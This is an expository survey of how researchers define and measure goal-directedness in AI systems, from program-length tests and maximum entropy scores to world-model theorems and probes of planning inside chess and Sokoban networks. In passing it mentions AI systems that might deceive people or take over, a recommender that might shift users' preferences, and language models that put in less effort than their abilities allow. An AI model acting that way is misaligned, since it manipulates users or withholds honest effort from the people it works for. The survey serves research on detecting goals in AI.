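The observer in the grid world had a short list of goals. To cover every possible goal and device, one can describe each as a computer program and weight a program of n bits by 2⁻ⁿ. A program ten bits shorter than another then gets about a thousand times the weight. This weighting gives a trivial utility function no advantage, because a program for it has to contain the agent's policy.

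Ronny Fernandez proposes a similar test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. The test counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected utility maximizer. The twitching robot fails because a very short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behavior as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the best consequences according to a trivial utility function.

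The length of a program depends on the programming language, but its lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. Fernandez concludes that people who use different languages will disagree by at most a constant about how agent-like a system is. But that constant can be large enough to change the answer. A general planning program together with a goal is itself a device, so describing a system as an agent is shorter than describing it as a device by at most the length of the planner. If the planner takes 5,000 bits in one language and is a single built-in command in another, a chess program may count as an agent in the first and a borderline case in the second.

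Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run. This penalizes a device that contains a planner, because planning is slow. But their method doesn't count the time needed to work out an agent's best actions, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each utility function twice. This may work, but the observed behavior gives no reason to count it exactly twice.

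Shah objected to Fernandez that passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical knowledge can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, he argued, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to Fernandez's looser version of the test, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as goal-directed is your best way of predicting it. It has less force against the shortest-program version, which doesn't depend on how much the laptop's owner knows. Another commenter pointed out that to apply the test to a new AI design, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare this with how various maximizers would behave, and by then we could probably see whether it would deceive us.

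### Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. In one version of her definition, the complexity C of a program combines its length, the memory it needs and the logarithm of the time it takes. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of beliefs about the environment, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

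C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g.

Here D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point. "Win at chess" takes a few lines to write down, but any program that plays as well as a grandmaster needs far more code or far more computing time, so a strong chess program has a high g. For a trivial utility function, the policy itself scores perfectly and is about as complex as the utility function, so g is close to zero. The twitching robot and the robot that follows a table of dice rolls are both examples of this.

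Kosoy's measure, g, also varies between languages by at most a constant. This variation matters less for very capable systems because g has no upper limit, while the number of bits saved by describing a system as an agent can't exceed the length of a planner.

The measure has two drawbacks. It combines having a goal with being good at something difficult, so a thermostat scores about zero even if it reliably keeps a room warm. It is also unclear how anyone would calculate it, because it depends on every policy that does equally well. Kosoy lists how much computation g requires as an open problem.

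### How well does a goal predict the mouse?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take the other approach and exclude the agent's own actions from what its utility can depend on. Following Dennett, they base their measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, on how well a goal predicts behavior.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

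To find out how well "it wants the cheese" predicts this, we have to say what a mouse that wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes would do. Many policies may achieve the same average utility, and MacDermott and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it assumes the least about the mouse. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a with probability

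P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ e^(βu(a′)),

where u(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. For the mouse, the best fit is β = ln 2. The weights are then 2 for going toward the cheese and ½ for going away, which gives a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8.

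The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to what the mouse actually does, minus the same average for random guessing:

- The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese gets 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- The difference is 0.19 nats. A nat is a unit of information, and 0.69 nats make one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

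If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the hypothesis can predict its behavior perfectly, so the logarithm is 0 and the mouse scores the full 0.69. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

For an agent that makes several decisions, the definition is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of options at each one, π_β is the policy with reliability β, and the average is over what the agent really does. The highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, so an agent with more choices to make can provide more evidence of a goal. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because half the value of β then gives the same predictions. An agent scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.

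Because β may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that anyone who objects can make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance.

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can choose some variables and take the highest score for any utility function that depends on them. For example, we might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the agent's actions now can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. This makes goals easier to detect, because we needn't always wait for distant results,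 but it also means that we can't tell from a high score whether the agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Mistakes and easy goals in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, avoiding the cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square up on 30% of moves. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

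In one experiment, a good policy was made to choose at random some of the time. Its goal-directedness score with respect to the environment's own reward was 2.4 when 10% of its choices were random, 0.20 at 50%, and 0.008 at 90%. A small neural network was also trained to find the utility function over states that gave the highest score, and the scores at the same three levels were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. Both sets of scores fall as behavior becomes more random, as they should.

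The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since a policy that makes the best move at least 90% of the time seems clearly directed at the real goal. One likely reason is that the formula treats serious mistakes as less probable than minor ones. This policy is as likely to step toward the cliff as to make any other mistake, so it looks much less competent than it is. The neural network could search for a utility function that better fits the mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent's mistakes are equally likely however serious they are, which would suit this policy better. How goal-directed a system looks therefore depends partly on what is assumed about the mistakes agents make.

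In the other experiment, the researchers made the goal easier by extending the goal region along the top row and the last column. They scored the best policy for each length of the region.

| Length of goal region | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When many policies achieve a goal, an agent's success is weaker evidence that it was pursuing that goal. The score for the real reward therefore mostly falls as the region grows. The score for the best utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewards only that part predicts its moves better than the real reward does. In the first row, the real reward scores higher than the utility function the network found. This can happen because the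 search may miss the best utility function, so the score it finds is only a lower limit on the best score.

A utility function over states can't reward every possible policy in CliffWorld. But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if utility may depend on the agent's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore tell us little. As with the theorem about final states, excluding actions works only if the remaining variables don't record the actions.

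An agent may also score close to zero if its goal involves something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence for goals that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them to different places.

### Unwilling or unable?

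A mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

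Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce towers averaging 15 cm, and the model's measured abilities should allow 17.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A model with poor abilities can score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involve three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. When a model measures a block, it gets the true height plus a random error, typically around 10%, but it can measure as often as it likes. Suppose two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high. A model that measures each once will pick the wrong one as taller about a third of the time, but if it averages 16 measurements of each, it will be wrong only about 4% of the time. There are four main tasks:

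- **Information gathering:** build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears 20% of the time.
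- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues also tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it used every skill as well as it had in these tests.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, usually with 30 runs per task and number of blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Their scores on the information gathering and combined tasks appeared to be slightly below 1, but the difference was too small to be certain. Both scored very high on planning and execution, although neither did that task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given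 arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. To test whether the models got worse as the conversation grew longer, the researchers took the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

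The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers compared how many times each model measured a single block or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

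These results are good evidence that a language model's willingness to do a task can differ from its ability. Low scores are harder to interpret, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals very well. The method also assumes that a model uses its full abilities on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate those abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

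*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes another attempt to account for differences in ability. The researchers first tested what an agent could do and then changed its environment. Changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it. Changing the circumstances is also the natural test of goal-directedness in Grace's sense, and by that test the agent did pursue its goal, though the pursuit was easy to disrupt.

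### What can't behavior reveal?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Even when the agent always acts perfectly, several reward functions may fit its behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), divided this ambiguity into two kinds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) summarizes the division. The first kind is harmless because it concerns only the zero point and unit of the rewards. The second comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the canal path may like canals or fast deliveries, and we can find out which by making the canal path slower. In principle, watching a perfect agent in environments with every possible set of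 dynamics removes the second kind of ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a worse problem arises when the agent may be irrational. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. A pair fits the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, at least three pairs fit:

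- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is the trivial utility function for π.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

More observation wouldn't help, because the result assumes that we already know the agent's entire policy. They argue that preferring simple explanations wouldn't help either. Every pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. The three pairs above add only a few lines to π, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person would also need to describe their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for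 goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A preference for simplicity doesn't even let us distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair that is about equally simple and produces the same behavior. So a person who wants to be happy and plans fairly well is hard to distinguish from one who wants to be miserable and plans very badly. The same ambiguity appeared when a mouse that always avoided the cheese got the top score for wanting it.

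Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the three simple pairs, and they support this with informal arguments. They acknowledge that some programming languages would make the realistic pair the simplest, but consider such languages unreasonable. Because people often agree about what others want, they infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions".

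Kosoy's definition assumes competence, because it credits an agent only with goals that it achieves well. It therefore can't recognize that a player who always loses wants to win. Kosoy conjectured that any sufficiently intelligent policy fits essentially one goal, meaning that if several goals fit, a policy that is optimal for one is nearly optimal for the others. She later thought her formal statement was probably false but hoped that another version would work. Assuming competence is risky when we study people, who often fail at what they want, but more reasonable for an AI system that we worry about because it succeeds.

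Even a good guess about an agent's goal may not tell us what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent's actions are guided by a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, and derive bounds on how the agent might behave in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavior alone.

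Suppose a warning light has always come on when the drawbridge was up, and the delivery robot has always taken the road when the light was on. The robot may be relying on the light or on the bridge itself. In a city where the lights are broken, it would take the road in one case and the canal in the other, even though its goal is the same and only its beliefs differ. We could find out which it relies on by switching off the light on an ordinary day, but only if we had thought to test the light.

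### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits an observer's model, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples concern extreme cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where a mouse that wants cheese can't be distinguished from one that wanders at random. This doesn't show that the measure is wrong. Every mouse in that maze scores 0 for wanting cheese, because no mouse can affect whether it gets any, and MacDermott and colleagues treat a score of 0 as an absence of evidence. Testing the mice in a maze with cheese could provide some evidence.

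It is harder to tell exactly what the mouse wants. It may want this piece of cheese or any piece, or it may just want to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now, or be willing to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always make the description of a goal more detailed, and that behavior often fits several descriptions. We can test many of them separately, for instance by replacing the cheese with olives or feeding the mouse beforehand. We can't test them all, so there will always be goals we haven't distinguished. Whether this matters depends on what we want to know. If we only need to keep the mouse out of the kitchen, for example, we don't need to know which cheese it prefers.

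They also consider two mice that each try to anticipate the other. The simple models fail in this case, and the more general ones soon take too long to compute. But Rajcic and Søgaard recognize that a phenomenon may still exist even if it is hard to measure within one model.

They are no more optimistic about looking inside a system, because different internal mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw numbers. The classifier did no better than chance, which they admit may reflect a weakness in the classifier. The experiment is also a narrow test of whether goals leave internal traces, because investigators can examine more than a network's raw numbers.

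Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score is independent of the observer's choices. The triangle that changed direction looked like an agent or a device depending on the observer's assumptions, and the subtitle of *Agents and Devices* is "A Relative Definition of Agency". But a measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who measures from the platform gets the same result. Similarly, once we fix the outcomes and the model of mistakes, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation.

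A stronger reply is that some of these measurements predict others. The researchers' perspective alone would not easily explain how the models ranked in Everitt and colleagues' four tasks, particularly since the ranking was similar when the researchers simply counted measurements. The evidence is modest because the study covered eight models that all stacked blocks. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as an established property.

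Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful in suitable settings, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear. But they would rather study how AI systems behave over time in realistic simulations with other agents, looking for signs such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. They concede that people may later use AI systems in ways that the simulations don't cover. Simulations also depend on the observer's choices about what to vary and record. In a simulation, though, researchers can block the mouse's path, or put another mouse in the maze, and see whether the first mouse still gets to the cheese.

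## Does agent-like behavior require agent-like machinery inside?

Agent-like behavior doesn't, in principle, require agent-like machinery. A large enough table of responses can reproduce everything a planner does without planning anything. But the table soon becomes too large to build as the number of situations grows, and some process still has to work out the responses. A compact system that does well in many different situations may therefore need something like a planner inside it, though nobody has proved this. One theorem shows that an agent competent at enough different goals contains information about how its environment works. Experiments have also found signs of planning inside several trained networks, but none shows that a network stores a utility function over outcomes and searches for the action that scores highest.

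### A table that copies a planner

Suppose the delivery robot plans its route. At each step it receives one of ten possible observations, such as "bridge up" or "road clear", works out where each action would lead, and takes the best one. An engineer could run this planner on every possible sequence of observations and record each action in a table. A second robot could then look up the observations it has received so far and take the action listed.

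The table needs 10 rows for the first step, another 100 for the second, and so on. For 20 steps it needs

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows.

At one byte per row, the table would take up about 110 million terabytes. The planner might fit in a few hundred lines of code, and it would also work on the 21st step. The table would need ten times as many rows to cover that step.

For the first 20 steps, any measure that depends only on behavior must give the two robots the same score. The second robot also passes the natural test of goal-directedness in Grace's sense. If someone closes the road, it takes another route, because one of its rows contains the planner's response to a closed road.

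In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that intelligence can't just be the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a large team listing all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the person replies, it picks a conversation that begins with the three lines typed so far, and so on.

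This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Philosophers call the machine "Blockhead", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often describe it as a knockdown objection to the view that such behavior is enough for intelligence.

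Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and a conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply to a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what is inside a system that engineers can build.

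One could instead define intelligence as responding sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns how the machine produces its responses. He also describes a machine that might avoid this exponential growth by calculating the movements of every particle in your body to find out what you would type, and he thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. But this machine is a poor example of agent-like behavior without agent-like machinery, because if you would plan your answer, the calculation has to reproduce the steps of your planning.

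### Where did the table come from?

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. By agent-like architecture he meant something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He admitted that these terms were vague, and that part of the problem was to find definitions that make the claim both true and useful.

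Garrabrant doesn't accept the lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to make a table that performs well may be to use a planner. He suggests that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables matches the planner's behavior exactly, but to find it you would have to know what the planner does or test which tables perform well.

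The claim can hold only with high probability, because filling in the table by rolling dice could produce a perfect one by luck. If each row has two possible actions, the chance of this for the 20-step table is 1 in 2^(1.1 × 10²⁰).

Animals with fixed routines are a harder case. The Sphex wasp responds to the same stimulus the same way every time, and natural selection produced the routine. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like architecture, but thought evolution alone might not produce anything much more agent-like than the wasp. If "search" covers any process that gathers information about outcomes, his claim becomes easy to defend, but we can then infer very little from it about the machinery inside a particular system.

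This matters when circumstances change. If the delivery robot receives an eleventh kind of observation, a planner inside it may be able to work out what to do. A planner that filled in the robot's table years ago can't help, because the table has no row for the new observation.

### The agent structure problem

Garrabrant's question became known as the agent structure problem. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short summary of its history, the problem became popular when John Wentworth used *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) to describe his own version and offer a bounty for progress. In 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six who tried to state the problem mathematically.

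Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* divides an agent into a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values used to choose among those results. Altair wants this description to cover explicit utility maximizers and also many less ideal systems that work in roughly the same way.

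The proposal is to test a large class of policies in a large class of environments, and then see what the successful ones have in common. "Policy" here refers to a program with its own memory, so that two programs can behave identically and still differ in structure. Write perf(π, t) for how well policy π does across all the environments in t steps, and len(π) for the length of its description. The policies that remain are those with

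perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n.

The environments have to vary, because if they were all mazes without loops, and success meant reaching the end, a program that always followed the left wall would pass every time. The limit on length rules out lookup tables. Altair's formalism allows only two observations, 0 and 1, so a table for t steps needs 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ rows. At one bit per row, a table within a 10,000-bit limit can cover only 12 steps. The limit can't be too strict, though, or it would exclude the planners too.

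Altair then supposes that each policy has a degree of agent structure, struct(π), which is 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem says that every remaining policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε shrinks toward 0 as the test gets longer and the required performance gets closer to the best possible. Someone could then work out the minimum amount of agent structure in a network from its size, how long it ran, and how well it did.

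This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined struct. Altair would be equally excited by a disproof, which would describe a policy that does well everywhere without being anything like an agent. A limit on length also doesn't exclude a large collection of rules of thumb. A network with 270 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can hold a one-bit-per-row table for only 31 steps, but it has plenty of room for rules like "keep to the left wall".

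### What must a capable agent know?

More is known about one of Altair's three parts, the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance.

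The environment must have finitely many states, each of which the agent can eventually reach from any other, and its probabilities must not change over time. Write P for the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

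Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to find out how often the delivery robot expects the drawbridge to be up. We tell it to visit the bridge 100 times and give it a goal that it can achieve either by finding the bridge up at most r times or by finding it up more than r times. The robot has to commit to one of these, and its choice of action reveals which. We then repeat this with different values of r.

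If the bridge is up 20% of the time, "more than 19 times" has a 54% chance of success, so the higher range is the better choice at r = 19. "At most 20 times" has a 56% chance, so the lower range is better at r = 20. The robot's switch between 19 and 20 therefore reveals a probability of about 20%. A robot that sometimes chooses badly may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

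With P = 0.2, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the formula gives an error of at most 6 percentage points. At a depth of 10,001, the maximum error falls to 0.6 points, or 1.8 points if the failure rate is 90%. An agent that can complete very long sequences must therefore have accurate information about the world, even if it fails most of the time.

But an agent needn't know much about rare events. If the bridge collapses on one trip in a million, the first of those agents could be wrong about the probability by a factor of 150. And an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't contain a model at all, because to choose between two actions it only has to know which is better. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it always acts perfectly.

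They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents.

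This result is much stronger than finding a utility function that fits an agent's behavior. Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to an agent whose preferences are consistent, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities.

Even so, a world model isn't a utility function. In the theorem, someone else supplies the goals, and the agent may have none of its own. The theorem also doesn't cover a chess program that can only play to win. It would apply if the program could pursue many other goals on request, such as moving a knight to each corner in turn.

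An agent can also have a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If we added a column for the goal to the lookup table and had the planner fill in the rows, the table would satisfy the theorem's conditions. We could then extract the probability that the bridge is up by comparing rows, even though no part of the second robot ever predicts anything.

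The term "world model" causes some of the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use it for many kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. Some researchers also use it for a network's internal record of the present state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. Richens and colleagues use it to mean something that predicts what will happen next.

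### Can a network play strong chess without search?

Chess programs traditionally search, trying out many sequences of moves and comparing the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the system runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

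The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

Search still improves chess play. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, their network was rated 2299. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a network with search, was rated 2858 with search and at most 2418 without it. A player rated 440 points higher should win more than 90% of the available game points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, though on a different scale from Lichess's.

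The searchless player could also fail to finish a game it was winning, as one would expect of something that doesn't follow a plan. When several moves all have a predicted winning chance of nearly 100%, the player may switch between different ways of winning because it has no memory of what it was doing. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions, so search contributed slightly to the rating of 2895.

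This system computes a number for each move and plays the move with the highest number, so it is close to an explicit utility maximizer that values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. But it has no visible procedure for working out what would happen after the move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's chosen move without computing a value for each option. These solved 66% of a set of puzzles, while small networks that predicted values solved 83%, but most of the gap seems to come from the value-predicting networks having more training examples. Two systems can therefore learn from the same expert and play fairly similar chess, even though only one compares values.

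The network uses no explicit search, but its 16 layers could in principle carry out a few steps of one as they process each position. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total number of parameters the same. Networks with 8 or more layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4, though going beyond 16 didn't help.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's network with its search switched off. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and its Lichess rating without search is over 2600. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where it stores information.

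"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela thinks ahead. It starts with 900,000 puzzles and keeps the 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version couldn't, because these were the most likely to require thinking ahead. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela chooses the knight move because it anticipates the rook move, its internal activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though nothing moves to h4 on the first turn.

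To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, let the network finish its calculation, and measured how much less likely it was to choose the right move. Replacing the tenth-layer numbers for the square where White's second move would land had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved would lower it only to about 37%.

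They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. It has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Cutting the one link between those two squares had a much larger effect than cutting all the others together. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting that link was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified White's second move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

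These tests make a strong case that the network looks ahead in some positions. A probe alone might find information that the network never uses, but the other experiments changed which move it chose. The tests still don't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether it compares several. They also picked difficult puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same tests to puzzles where the network loses track of the right move, and concluded that its learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism in a network therefore doesn't show that the mechanism determines what the network does.

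Both chess networks learned from programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's estimates, and this version of Leela learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's search. Both networks fit Garrabrant's suggestion easily, since each learned from a planner. A network that had never learned from a planner would be a better test of whether planning can arise by itself.

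### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a search program or an explicit model of the game.

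Researchers already knew that networks of this design behave as if they plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the networks do better with extra time to compute before moving. But Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network, because complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behavior. They count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these evaluations influence what it does.

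The researchers guessed that the network might record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never" if either won't happen. Probes with only 160 parameters could read both facts from the network far better than similar probes could from the picture of the board. The probes' answers, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

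The arrows changed as the network computed. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels the network first marked a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately.

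They then edited the plans. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route. In 200 the player could walk to the boxes by either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either route. The network normally took the short route. They changed its internal numbers to mark the short route as "never" and to point the first arrow along the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in directions taken from untrained probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

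| Layer edited | Walking: real edit | Walking: control | Pushing: real edit | Pushing: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

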